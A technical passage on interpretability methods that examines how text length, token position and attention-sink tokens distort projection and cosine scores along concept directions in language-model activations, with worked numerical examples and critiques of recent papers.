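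Comparing topics is a rough way to check whether a score follows length in long conversations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) projects average response activations onto a direction that tracks how close a model is to its default assistant persona. All three models drifted away from that persona in conversations about therapy or the philosophy of AI, while drift in writing tasks varied by model. Position rises in every conversation, so drift caused by position alone should appear in all topics. But message lengths may differ between topics, so a stricter comparison would match token counts as well as numbers of turns.

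Length can also affect scores through a vector's direction, even when all the norms are equal. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) used three probes on sentence embeddings, vectors that represent whole sentences, to predict how many separate statements human annotators would find in a sentence. Token count alone had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' counts, higher than two of the probes. Part of that correlation is legitimate, because longer sentences do contain more statements. Controlling for length lowered the probes' correlations from 0.77–0.83 to 0.40–0.49. All the embeddings had unit norm, so the length information in the probes' predictions must have come from direction. The probes also picked up more than length, since in 2,341 pairs of sentences with equal token counts but different numbers of statements, they identified the sentence with more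 statements 67% to 71% of the time.

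## Dividing by the norm

The raw projection score is the norm times the cosine, so dividing by the norm is a natural way to try to remove the effect of activation size. There are several ways to do this, and they remove different things. One of them, taking the cosine of an averaged activation, can create a length trend that the raw score didn't have.

### Five formulas

In this table, h_i is the activation at token i and h̄ is the average of a text's n activations. The vector g holds RMSNorm's learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. R is a typical norm for the layer, such as the median over ordinary tokens in many texts.

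| Variant | Formula | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine at one token | h·v / ‖h‖ | Differences in norm between texts | Any position part along v |
| Mean of token cosines | (1/n) Σ h_i·v / ‖h_i‖ | The extra weight of large tokens | Dilution of a first token whose cosine differs from the rest |
| Cosine of the mean activation | h̄·v / ‖h̄‖ | The size of the average | The extra weight of large tokens, plus a new length trend |
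| Projection after RMSNorm | √d (g ⊙ h)·v / ‖h‖ | Differences in norm between texts | Any position part along the reweighted direction |
| Projection over a typical norm | h·v / R | Growth through the layers | Every length trend at a fixed layer |

The mean of token cosines is useful when two sets of tokens differ in norm. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) compares how strongly a direction responds to two sets of tokens by taking the ratio of their mean cosines. This ratio depends only on the angles, whereas a ratio of mean projections would also depend on the norms in each set.

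Applying the model's own RMSNorm seems closest to what a block receives, but it changes the direction being measured. The learned weights can move from the activation to the direction:

√d (g ⊙ h)·v / ‖h‖ = √d h·(g ⊙ v) / ‖h‖

The score is therefore a constant times the cosine between h and g ⊙ v, not v. A researcher using this variant should compute the concept direction from activations after RMSNorm. The attention and feed-forward blocks have different learned weights, so each layer has two such scores.

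Dividing by a typical norm R only changes the units, because R is the same for every text. This helps when a score combines layers, as Zou and colleagues' lie detector does, since each layer then has about equal weight if the cosines are similar. R has to be calculated for the layer as a whole, not for each text. In the invented example with a first token of norm 600 and other tokens of norm 40, a text's average norm is 96 at 10 tokens and 45.6 at 100. Dividing by that average would make the score depend on length again, because longer texts dilute the first token's large norm.

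### Evidence that direction carries the concept

The main argument for dividing by the norm is that every block in a pre-norm transformer receives a rescaled activation. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) swapped either the directions or the norms of random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping norms, as measured by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Part of this ratio arises because two random tokens often have similar norms but very different directions, so swapping their directions is a larger change. The result shows that natural differences in direction matter far more than natural differences in norm, but not that the norm has no effect.

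Their main experiment concerns sparse autoencoders. These learn thousands of directions and describe each activation by the few that respond most strongly to it. The response is normally a dot product. Naihin and Stambler replaced it with

‖h‖^a × cosine

up to learned constants, after subtracting a learned offset from h, and let training choose the exponent a. With a = 1 this is the dot product, and with a = 0 it is the cosine. In Qwen3-8B, a settled at about 0.26, at which a norm 15 times as large only doubles the score. When every direction had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. Training started from a = 0, which may have helped to keep the values low.

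The new score also raised the accuracy of the single best direction from 66.7% to 81.3% across eight classification datasets. The standard autoencoder had used most of its directions for large activations. Among its directions with no counterpart in the new version, 86% of responses were on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. This is strong evidence that dot products can favor size over content, but the effect arises because directions compete for a limited number of places during training. A concept direction computed from contrast pairs doesn't compete in this way, so the new score may not improve its accuracy.

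There were two exceptions. The dot product beat the cosine by 3.5 points on sentiment, and Naihin and Stambler suggest that the norm carries information about sentiment. Aparin and Gaintseva's probes don't support this, although they used other models. Their classifiers, given only the norm, were 45% to 55% accurate on two sentiment datasets. The cosine's advantage also disappeared in deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm, for reasons that are still unknown. Naihin and Stambler tentatively suggest that subtracting the mean of the coordinates preserves some information about the norm. But multiplying an activation by a constant multiplies its standard deviation by the same constant, so LayerNorm cancels the change just as RMSNorm does.

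Aparin and Gaintseva's probes are still the most direct evidence that dividing by the norm loses little. Across all 28 combinations of seven models and four datasets, probe accuracy with raw and unit-length activations differed by at most 0.9 points, and the norm alone gave at most 57.9% accuracy. This holds even in Gemma-2-9B-it, where norms vary far more than in the other models.

However, equal accuracy doesn't show that dividing by the norm improves a score. A linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin gives h and 1.5h the same label, because the label depends only on the sign of the dot product. The norm has more effect when a researcher compares the sizes of scores.

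How much dividing by the norm helps at the last prompt token depends on the model. Suppose that cosines have mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.02, and vary independently of the norms. The measured variation in norm is 8.0% for the Llama model, so the standard deviation of the raw score would be 41% of its mean. Dividing would reduce this only to 40%. For Gemma, whose norms vary by 52.7%, dividing would reduce it from 69% to 40%.

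Research on angular scoring hasn't yet shown that dividing by the norm helps in practice. Llorente-Saguer fits a normal distribution to the angles of 200 harmless prompts and flags prompts whose angle is unlikely under that distribution. In six versions of two small Qwen models, this separated harmful from ordinary prompts with an AUC of 0.937 to 0.964. Llorente-Saguer compares the angle with several other measures, but not with the raw projection on the same direction.

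The harmful prompts' angles also had a standard deviation of only 0.03 to 0.05 radians, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for ordinary prompts. Llorente-Saguer's simplest explanation is that the harmful prompts share a narrow template. A template could also give them similar lengths, in which case the angle might partly reflect position. Using the angle instead of the cosine makes no difference here, because the angle always falls as the cosine rises.

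### The norm still affects generation

A norm that carries no information about a concept can still influence what the model writes. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this with steering. At one layer, they rotated the activation of every token until its cosine with the concept direction reached a target, then multiplied the norm by a fixed factor. These are the resulting perplexities, relative to the unsteered model:

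| Target cosine | Norm unchanged | Norm 1.2 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

At the strongest setting, increasing the norm by a factor of 1.2 improved perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. The effect on the intended concept was much less sensitive to the norm, and task results stayed within 2.5 points across all the norm factors tested.

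Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that a larger norm gives the activation more capacity, so that the concept leaves room for other information. This is hard to reconcile with RMSNorm, which gives the next block practically the same input whatever the factor. The difference has to arise when blocks add their outputs to the activation, since the same output changes a larger vector's direction less. After strong steering, later blocks receive unusual inputs and may respond badly to them, so weakening those blocks' influence could help. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the absence of any benefit at a target of 0.1.

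When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector to every token, restoring the original norms afterwards also hardly changed the results. The norm seems to matter most when steering is strong enough to damage the model's output, as at the target of 0.7, where perplexity is at least 83 times normal. That is a good reason not to treat the norm as irrelevant in steering, but a weak objection to dividing by it when the goal is only to measure a concept in ordinary text.

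### Averaging before or after dividing

For a score over many tokens, the order of the two steps matters. Suppose that every token has norm 40 and projection 2, that the shared mean μ has norm 20, and that the rest of each activation is independent noise. The noise then has an average squared norm of 1,600 − 400 = 1,200. Averaging n tokens keeps the shared mean and divides the squared norm of the noise by n:

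‖h̄‖² ≈ 400 + 1,200/n

The norm of the average is therefore 40 at one token, 22.8 at 10 and 20.3 at 100. The mean projection stays at 2, so the cosine of the average rises from 0.05 to 0.088 and then 0.099. It almost doubles even though neither the raw score nor any single token's cosine changes. If the researcher divides each token's projection by its norm before averaging, the score stays at 0.05.

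The next table adds a first token with norm 600 and projection −30, so its cosine is −0.05. For the cosine of the mean, it also assumes that this token is at right angles to the shared mean:

| Score for neutral text | First token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | Left out | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Mean of token cosines | Left out | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
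| Cosine of the mean activation | Left out | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| Mean projection | Included | −1.20 | 1.68 | 1.97 |
| Mean of token cosines | Included | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Cosine of the mean activation | Included | −0.019 | 0.080 | 0.098 |

With the first token included, the mean of token cosines is 0.05 − 0.1/n, so it still rises slightly with input length. For comparison, the concept raises an ordinary token's projection from 2 to 3.2 and its cosine from 0.05 to 0.08. Between 10 and 100 tokens, the mean projection rises by 2.4 times the concept's effect on projection, while the mean of token cosines rises by only 0.3 times the concept's effect on cosine.

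The remaining trend comes from the first token's direction, which dividing by the norm doesn't change. If one coordinate holds nearly all of that token's norm, the token's cosine with v is roughly plus or minus v's entry in that coordinate, which could be close to zero or quite large. A first token with a cosine of 1 would add 0.095 to the mean over 10 tokens, about three times the concept's effect.

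Large coordinates also make cosines between concept directions unreliable. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probe directions for safety in a base model and its successor. For one maths model, the raw cosines varied from 0.63 to 0.99 between splits of the data because a few very large coordinates dominated them. The study therefore divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model before computing its main cosines. Dividing by the norm instead would leave the large coordinates just as dominant, because it scales all coordinates equally.

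### A proof that mean-pooled cosine rises with length

*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* proves a similar result for the cosine between two averaged texts. Its model is again a shared mean μ plus independent noise, with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. If x̄ is the average of m such tokens, then

x̄ = μ + (σ/√m) ε

where ε is random noise with an average squared norm of d. Let ȳ be the average of another n tokens. The two noise terms are independent, so they contribute nothing on average to the dot product x̄·ȳ, which averages ‖μ‖². They do lengthen the vectors, since

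average of ‖x̄‖² = ‖μ‖² + σ²d/m

and likewise for ȳ with n. Dividing the dot product by the two norms gives, when d is large,

cos(x̄, ȳ) ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), where ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖²

This increases with both m and n. For a fixed unit vector v, the same steps give

cos(x̄, v) ≈ (μ·v / ‖μ‖) / √(1 + ρ/m)

In the invented example, ρ is 3 and μ·v/‖μ‖ is 0.1, which gives the cosines of 0.05, 0.088 and 0.099.

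ρ measures the noise relative to the shared mean. Two single tokens have a cosine of about 1/(1 + ρ), so a typical cosine of 0.5 corresponds to ρ = 1. A stronger shared mean makes ρ smaller and weakens the length effect. The paper treats ρ as a measure of how strongly activations share a direction, but ρ falls as they share it more strongly, so the paper's explanation of why CLIP shows no length effect with mean pooling doesn't hold.

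The paper tests the formula without a language model, using 200 pairs of texts made from random vectors with 4,096 coordinates. One text in each pair had 100 tokens and the other had between 100 and 333. The cosine followed the formula, which predicts a rise from about 0.71 to 0.79 as the second text gets longer. The test confirms the arithmetic but exaggerates the likely size of the effect, because its ρ of about 41 implies a cosine of only 0.02 between single tokens, and real models usually have much higher values.

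The main experiment used 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For four code models, the paper measured "Python proximity", which is how much more similar a solution is to the Python version than to the versions in other languages. The length ratio, which is the shorter token count divided by the longer, explained 52% to 75% of the variance in Python proximity. Syntax tree depth and the share of common tokens added at most about one percentage point. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in similarity between English and French sentences, and 33% between English and German ones.

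These correlations are strong, but the formula may not fully explain them. Python solutions have the fewest tokens, and by the formula shorter texts should have lower cosines with everything else. Length should therefore make Python look less similar to the other languages, but the paper concludes that length inflates the similarity.

A first token with massive activations might also contribute. It makes up a larger share of a shorter text's average, so the averages of two texts of unequal length would point in different directions. Repeating the analysis without the first token would test this.

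### The proposed alternative

The paper recommends centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole sets of activations without averaging them first. Let X and Y be matrices with one row for each token and the same number of rows. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each row of X needs a partner in Y, so the paper pairs tokens that are spelled the same in both texts and leaves out the others.

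In CodeLlama-7B, replacing the cosine with CKA reduced the variance explained by length and the two other predictors from 72% to 13%. The standardised coefficient for length changed from +0.86 to −0.37. This remaining length effect is weaker and in the opposite direction, and it might come from the selection of shared tokens. For the pairs of natural languages, length explained less than 1% of the variance. CKA also averaged 0.9997 in Mistral-7B, so close to its maximum of 1 that it could show very little difference in content.

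The paper's account of why CKA works is also inconsistent. It first describes a shift by μ as a linear transformation that CKA ignores, but later notes that its version of CKA changes when the activations shift. Subtracting each coordinate's mean over the tokens before computing CKA, as the word "centered" suggests, would remove μ.

CKA can't replace a projection score because it compares two sets of activations and doesn't measure either along a concept direction. A simpler solution for concept scores is to average token projections or token cosines, neither of which has a denominator that shrinks with length.

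### The same effect in real texts

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show a rise with length when content stays the same. They took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words, cut each one to several lengths, and computed the average cosine between comments. They used encoders, models that turn a whole text into one vector:

| Encoder | 10 words | 150 words |
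|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 |

A third encoder, mpnet, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 without a steady trend.

The cosine rises less in DeBERTa, which averages over tokens, than the formula predicts. If we choose ρ to match the value at 10 words, the formula predicts a cosine of about 0.993 at 150 words. Tokens within a comment are correlated, so their differences from μ don't cancel as independent noise would. Other causes may also contribute, because every token in these encoders attends to the whole text, so cutting the text changes the activations that remain.

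Another measurement, the cosine between a comment and the average direction of all comments, is more like a concept score because it uses a fixed direction. It correlated with the logarithm of the comment's length at 0.52 in DeBERTa and 0.60 in BGE. A concept direction that overlaps with the average direction could pick up some of this trend.

### Offsets along the concept direction

Even at a single token, the cosine keeps any offset that position or the shared mean adds along v. With the decomposition of an activation into a shared mean, a position part and a content part,

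cosine = (μ·v + p_t·v + c·v) / ‖h‖

Dividing by ‖h‖ rescales all three terms but can't remove a non-zero offset. In the earlier last-token example, neutral texts scored 2.4 at 10 tokens and 2.1 at 100. With a norm of 40 at both lengths, the cosines are 0.060 and 0.053, so the score still falls by an eighth.

Dividing by the norm can also make scores differ between texts whose raw scores are equal. The term μ·v cancels when we compare raw scores, but in the cosine it becomes μ·v/‖h‖, which doesn't cancel if the norms differ. Suppose μ·v is 2 and two neutral texts have no position or content part along v. If their norms are 36 and 44, their raw scores are equal but their cosines are 0.056 and 0.045. That gap is a third of the concept's effect in the invented example.

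Whether to divide therefore depends on why norms vary. If whole activations scale up and down, the raw score varies with the norm and the cosine is the better measure. If the norm grows because of a component at right angles to v, the raw score is unaffected and dividing distorts it. A researcher can distinguish these cases by grouping neutral texts of equal length by their activation norm and comparing the groups' average scores. If the average raw score moves away from zero in proportion to the norm, that supports dividing. If the average raw score stays level and the cosine moves towards zero as norms grow, the raw score is better.

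### Dividing after a subtraction

Subtracting an average activation is one way to remove a shared offset, but dividing by the norm afterwards can be risky. If a text is close to the average, subtraction leaves a short remainder, and dividing stretches it to the same length as the others. Suppose a typical text has a remainder of norm 1 and a projection of 0.3, while an unusual text has a remainder of norm 10 and a projection of 2. The unusual text has the larger projection, but its cosine is 0.2, compared with 0.3 for the typical text.

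*Res²CLIP* (2026), a method for finding defects in images, uses projections instead of cosines for this reason. It subtracts what an image region has in common with normal examples. In a normal region, the remainder is close to zero and mostly noise. Dividing by the remainder's norm would turn that noise into a high defect score, while the projection stays near zero.

Liu and Shu found that subtracting the mean and then dividing by the norm can even reverse a result. They reanalysed 293 short stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which some writers saw a story idea from an AI model. With the original embeddings, stories by writers who saw one such idea were more alike than stories by unaided writers, by 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations depending on the encoder. After Liu and Shu subtracted the average embedding and rescaled the remainders to unit length, the same stories appeared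 less alike than the unaided ones, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the average, so their remainders were shorter and the rescaling enlarged their differences more. The original effect returned when they used a measure based on squared distances, without the rescaling.

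## Subtracting position averages and leaving out sink tokens

Position or the first token can add an offset along the concept direction v. Dividing by the norm doesn't remove this offset, but a researcher can leave out the tokens that cause it or subtract its average value at each position.

### Finding and dropping the sinks

The simplest step is to leave the BOS token out of the mean, sum or maximum. In models that add no BOS token, the researcher should leave out the first token instead, because it usually becomes the sink.

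Later sinks, such as full stops in some models, have no fixed position, but the researcher can find them by their large norms. The researcher runs a few hundred neutral texts through the model, takes the median norm of all their tokens at a middle layer, and drops every token whose norm is more than, say, five times the median. In the invented example the median is 40, so the first token's norm of 600 is 15 times the median. A text's average norm is a worse baseline because the sinks raise it. If a 10-token text contains two sinks of norm 600 and eight tokens of norm 40, its average norm is 152. Each sink's norm is then less than four times the average, so a cutoff of five times the average would miss both.

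A middle layer works best for identifying sink tokens because massive activations are missing from the earliest layers and often from the last ones. The researcher can then drop those tokens at every layer.

No single norm cutoff suits every model. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) compared the first token's norm with that of other tokens in 16 models. Across layers, the ratio peaked at 310 in Llama-3.1-8B, 203 in Mistral-7B and 11 in Gemma-3-12b, but at only 3.4 to 5.7 in five Qwen3.5 models and 1.5 to 2.7 in three OLMo-2 models. A cutoff ratio of five would miss the first token in most of the Qwen3.5 models, so it is safer to always drop the first token and use norms only to look for later sinks.

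Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) use a cruder rule in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. To find directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they average activations over short stories from the 50th token onwards. This also skips the early positions, where Ruscio and colleagues found that absolute position affects attention most. With this rule, a text of fewer than 50 tokens gets no score, and a concept that appears only in the opening sentence is missed.

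### How much one token can change an average

The experiments of Gahtan and colleagues show how strongly a large first token can distort a measurement, although they measure similarity between layers and not projection onto a concept direction. They averaged the activations of each of 10,000 web passages, which gave one vector per passage at every layer. They then used CKA to compare the layers with one another. Their "effective depth" formula simplifies to

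effective depth = 1 / (average CKA over all pairs of layers)

where the average includes each layer's similarity of 1 with itself. If all L layers were identical, the effective depth would be 1, and if they had nothing in common it would be L.

Low values are normal, because each layer only adds to what is already in the residual stream. If every layer added an unrelated update of the same size, the effective depth would be 2L/(L + 1), just under 2. The "gap" is the percentage by which a model falls below this reference, so a positive gap means the layers are more alike than unrelated updates would make them.

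Gahtan and colleagues recomputed the gap in several ways. They read only position 1, the token after the first; they rescaled every token to unit norm before averaging; or they removed the one or three leading principal components of the passage averages:

| Model | All tokens | Position 1 only | Tokens rescaled | One component removed | Three components removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +23.9% | +41.0% | +41.3% | +38.6% | +35.1% |
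| Mistral-7B | +21.1% | +33.4% | +42.0% | +34.8% | +33.0% |
| Gemma-3-12b | −17.0% | +41.6% | +34.4% | +31.4% | +26.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | +41.2% | +34.5% | +41.1% | +36.4% | +33.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +40.9% | +16.4% | +44.3% | +39.2% | +35.5% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding BOS raised the gap from about 24% to 41%, which means that the average similarity between layers rose from 0.68 to 0.87. In Gemma-3-12b, all four changes turned a negative gap into a positive one. (A second table in the paper gives +35.3% instead of +41.6% for position 1 in Gemma, which doesn't affect the sign.)

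The position-1 result is not a clean test of excluding BOS, because it also replaces the average of a whole passage with a single token near the start. That change alone can have a large effect. In Qwen3.5-9B, the gap fell from 41% to 16% even though the first token is only moderately large. Rescaling is the better test because it keeps every token and removes only the differences in size. In Llama, it gave almost the same result as position 1, which is good evidence that a few oversized tokens had distorted the original figure. In OLMo-2-7B, whose first token is hardly larger than the others, rescaling changed nothing.

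The distortion in Llama may itself be a length effect. BOS adds the same vector, divided by n, to the average of every passage of n tokens. If all passages had the same length, this term would be identical for all of them, and CKA would remove it by subtracting the mean over passages. Repeating the measurement on passages of equal length would show whether differences in length cause the distortion.

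### Position means step by step

Leaving out the sinks doesn't touch the smaller offsets at ordinary positions. To remove those, a researcher can subtract the position mean:

1. Collect N neutral texts with at least T tokens each, cut them all to T tokens, and put them in the same template as the texts under study.
2. Run the model on them and record the activation at every position t of the chosen layer.
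3. Average over the texts at each position, which gives the position mean m_t.
4. In a new text, subtract m_t from the activation at position t, project the difference onto v, and combine the results with the usual readout.

Because the dot product distributes over subtraction,

(h_t − m_t)·v = h_t·v − b_t, where b_t = m_t·v

For a fixed direction, the researcher needs to store only one number, b_t, for each position in each layer. With 32 layers and 1,000 positions, that is 32,000 numbers instead of the 131 million in the full vectors. Subtracting b_t removes the shared mean and the position part of the earlier decomposition, leaving only the content part.

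In the invented example, b_t is 30 at the first token and 2 everywhere else. These are the mean scores under different treatments:

| Treatment | Text | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Neutral | 4.80 | 2.28 | 2.03 |
| None | Concept-bearing | 5.88 | 3.47 | 3.23 |
| One global mean subtracted | Neutral | 2.80 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| One global mean subtracted | Concept-bearing | 3.88 | 1.47 | 1.23 |
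| Position means subtracted | Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position means subtracted | Concept-bearing | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Position means subtracted, first token dropped | Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position means subtracted, first token dropped | Concept-bearing | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

After subtracting the average activation at each position, neutral text scores 0 at every length. The score for text that contains the concept still rises slightly, from 1.08 at 10 tokens to 1.19 at 100, because the first token carries no concept and makes up a tenth of the shorter text. Leaving out the first token as well removes this increase.

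The method also removes the trend in the earlier last-token example, because b_t there equals the average neutral score at each length. It doesn't remove the trend from a maximum over tokens, which still rises with the number of tokens.

The position means are estimated from reference texts, so they have sampling error. If single-token projections have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of b_t is 0.08 with 100 reference texts and 0.01 with 6,400, which is about the number Song and Zhong use. When the score is read from the last token, an error in b_t shifts every text of the same length by the same amount, so scoring more texts doesn't reduce it.

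### One global mean

Many researchers subtract a single mean instead. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) subtracts the average activation over 100 baseline words from a word's activation. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compares the activations of 5,000 nouns with a model's answers in word-association tasks, and subtracts the average over all the nouns.

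Both compare activations by cosine, and subtracting a single mean helps a great deal with that. If activations have norm 40 and share a mean of norm 20, two unrelated ones have a cosine of about 400/1,600, or 0.25. Subtracting the mean lowers this to about 0. But the subtraction leaves the whole length trend in an average of raw projections, as the table shows.

Subtracting a global mean can also remove the position average if all the texts share one format. In one of their set-ups, Schiekiera and colleagues insert each noun into the same question about its meaning, so every noun starts at the same position. Because they compute a separate mean for each set-up, subtracting it also removes the effect of position. The method in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* instead gives the model the word alone and averages over its tokens. A name of several tokens then covers later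 positions than a one-token baseline word, and these positions are at the very start of the input, where position matters most.

### Removing principal components

Another approach removes whole directions from the activations. If u₁ to u_k are the leading principal components of activations on neutral texts, the researcher subtracts the activation's projection onto each of them. For a projection score, this is the same as changing the concept direction:

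v′ = v − (u₁·v)u₁ − … − (u_k·v)u_k

Sofroniew and colleagues remove enough components of neutral-text activations to explain 50% of the variance. This rule can fail if the neutral texts still contain sink tokens. In a 100-token text from the invented example, the first token has a squared norm of 360,000, while the squared norms of the other 99 tokens total 158,400. A single component along the sink token's activation would then explain more than half of the variance, so the rule would remove only that component and leave all ordinary position effects in the score.

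The result also depends on how many components are removed. In Gemma-3-27B, Gahtan and colleagues measured a gap of −8.3% with all tokens, +3.0% after removing one component and +28.0% after removing three. The leading components are the directions of greatest variance, which may not contain position and may contain the concept.

A more targeted version computes the components from the position means instead of from individual activations. In the models Song and Zhong studied, the position vectors occupy only about ten dimensions, so removing that many components would bring nearly every position's offset along v′ to zero. This would still work if a template shifted all the tokens by 20 positions, whereas subtracting m_t would then use the wrong means. It would also remove any concept signal along those dimensions, which is probably small in GPT-2 but could be larger in Llama 2, where position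 and context overlap more. Song and Zhong note that the position vectors may collapse into fewer dimensions in the last few layers, so the researcher should compute the components separately for each layer.

### When position means mislead

Position means become unreliable at late positions if few reference texts are that long. If only 64 of 6,400 reference texts reach position 2,000, the standard error of b_t there is 0.1, compared with 0.01 if all of them did. Those 64 are also unlikely to be typical, since very long documents may be contracts or computer code. Using only texts that reach the last position avoids this selection. Because the position vectors follow a smooth curve, the researcher can also average b_t over neighbouring positions. Averaging over 25 positions would reduce the error up to fivefold, but should be avoided near the start of the text, where the values change quickly.

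Chat templates shift the positions of a text's tokens. If a template puts 20 tokens before the text, the text's tenth token is at position 30. Position means computed from plain texts would then be wrong for both the text and the template, and the template could still shift the mean score of a short text more than that of a long one. Computing the means from reference texts in the same template avoids the problem for the tokens before the text. The tokens after the text, such as the marker that opens the model's turn, change position with the text's length, so they need a separate mean for each length.

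Sinks without a fixed position cause a similar problem. Suppose the first full stop in a text projects 30 and is equally likely to fall at any of 25 positions. Each of those positions then contains the sink in 4% of the reference texts, which raises the mean projection there from 2 to 3.12. After subtraction, an ordinary neutral token at one of these positions scores −1.12, and the full stop scores 26.88. The researcher should therefore drop such sinks from both the reference texts and the new texts before computing any averages.

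Reference texts of a different kind from the scored texts can add their own content to the position averages. With encyclopedia articles, for example, the means at the first positions describe how such articles open, which is a poor baseline for a chat message. Song and Zhong found that position vectors keep their smooth, low-dimensional form on unfamiliar material, such as computer code in GPT-2. This suggests that the curve keeps a similar shape, but it doesn't show that the vectors are the same. In Llama 2, the position part's relative size was three times as large on code as on Wikipedia text. One can check whether the choice of reference texts matters by computing b_t from two kinds. If the two curves differ only by a constant, either will remove the length trend, but if their shapes differ, the choice will affect the result.

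The most serious risk of subtracting position averages is removing a real signal. Suppose a model becomes steadily more emotional over long conversations, so its average score rises from 2 to 3.2. If the researcher computes the position averages from those same conversations, the average score becomes 0 at every position and the trend vanishes. If a quarter of the reference texts contain the same build-up, a quarter of the rise disappears. Using unrelated neutral texts usually avoids this, but some concepts build up in almost all texts. For example, stories tend to grow tenser, and arguments move towards their conclusions.

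For such concepts, averaging over natural texts can't separate the concept from position. Sequences of random tokens might help, since they have no content to build up. If b_t also rises with random tokens, the rise probably comes from position, but if it rises only in natural text, the rise could reflect the concept. Random tokens are so unlike ordinary input, though, that the comparison would be suggestive at best.

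### Spread and standardized scores

Subtracting b_t moves the average score at position t to zero but leaves the spread as it was, because b_t is the same number for every text. If neutral scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 at position 3 and 0.8 at position 100, a threshold of 1.6 still flags about 16% of neutral tokens at the first position and 2.3% at the second. Removing this difference takes a division:

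z_t = (h_t·v − b_t) / s_t

where s_t is the standard deviation of the reference scores at position t.

In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) change the output of an attention head and measure the effect at later points in the model along a fixed direction. They express each effect in units of the standard deviation of reference activations along that direction, which makes points with very different activation sizes comparable. But this scaling would leave a length trend in place, because it divides every score at a given point by the same number for all texts.

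Whether to divide by the standard deviation at each position depends on why the spread changes. Suppose norms grow from 40 to 60 along a text while the cosines stay the same. After centering, neutral scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 at the start and 1.2 at the end, and the concept adds 1.2 at the start and 1.8 at the end. Dividing the concept's contribution by the standard deviation gives 1.5 in both places, so equal amounts of the concept receive equal scores.

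With a mean readout, the spread of scores shrinks as texts get longer. In the earlier example with independent tokens, the standard deviation was 0.25 at 10 tokens and 0.08 at 100, while the concept adds 1.2 at both lengths once the first token is left out. Dividing by these standard deviations gives a fixed threshold the same false-alarm rate at both lengths, which is useful for a detector. But it turns the concept's 1.2 into 4.7 for the short text and 15 for the long one. To compare how strongly two texts express a concept, a researcher should therefore use the centered score without this division.

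Some researchers normalize activations with the mean and standard deviation of the text itself. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, look for neurons that respond when a reasoning step raises or lowers the model's chance of answering correctly. For each coordinate, they subtract the mean over the response's tokens, divide by the standard deviation over those tokens, and average within each paragraph. This suits their search for changes within a response.

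Subtracting each response's own mean would not suit a comparison between responses, because every response would then average zero, even one that expresses a concept strongly throughout. It also creates a new length effect. Suppose a response has P paragraphs of equal length and one scores Δ higher than the rest. That paragraph raises the response's mean by Δ/P, so subtracting the mean leaves it at Δ(1 − 1/P). The remaining score is 90% of Δ in a response with ten paragraphs and 50% in a response with two, and a response with only one paragraph always scores zero.

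## Matching length in prompts and baselines

Subtracting position averages requires an estimate of how scores change with length. Researchers can avoid that estimate by comparing texts of equal length. Lengths have to match within the contrast pairs that define the concept direction v, and between a scored text and the neutral texts that serve as its baseline. If the texts within the contrast pairs differ in length, a good baseline can't correct this, because the resulting direction may hardly respond to the concept.

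### How length gets into the direction

Suppose a researcher averages activations over whole prompts, including the first token. Let S be the first token's activation, with norm 600 as in the invented example, and let A be the average activation of the other tokens in neutral text. The concept adds 1.2v to each of those other tokens. If the concept-bearing prompts have n₊ tokens and the neutral ones n₋, the mean activations of the two sets are

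m₊ = A + 1.2v + (S − A − 1.2v)/n₊

m₋ = A + (S − A)/n₋

and their difference is

m₊ − m₋ = 1.2(1 − 1/n₊) v + (1/n₊ − 1/n₋)(S − A)

When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero and the difference points exactly along v. With lengths of 20 and 10 tokens, the part along v has a norm of 1.14, while the last term has a norm of about 600/20 = 30. That is close to the norm of an ordinary token and 26 times that of the part along v.

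The computed direction is then almost the reverse of the sink's direction. The first token also has a projection of 30 on v, so the sink's contribution to the difference (−1.40 along v) outweighs the concept's (1.14), leaving a projection of −0.26. Along the new direction, the concept lowers an ordinary token's score by about 0.01 instead of raising it by 1.2. The first token projects about −600, which adds −60 to the mean score of a 10-token text but only −6 to that of a 100-token text. Longer texts therefore score higher, whatever they are about. A researcher may not notice, because the direction will still separate new prompts from the same source, where those with the concept are again longer.

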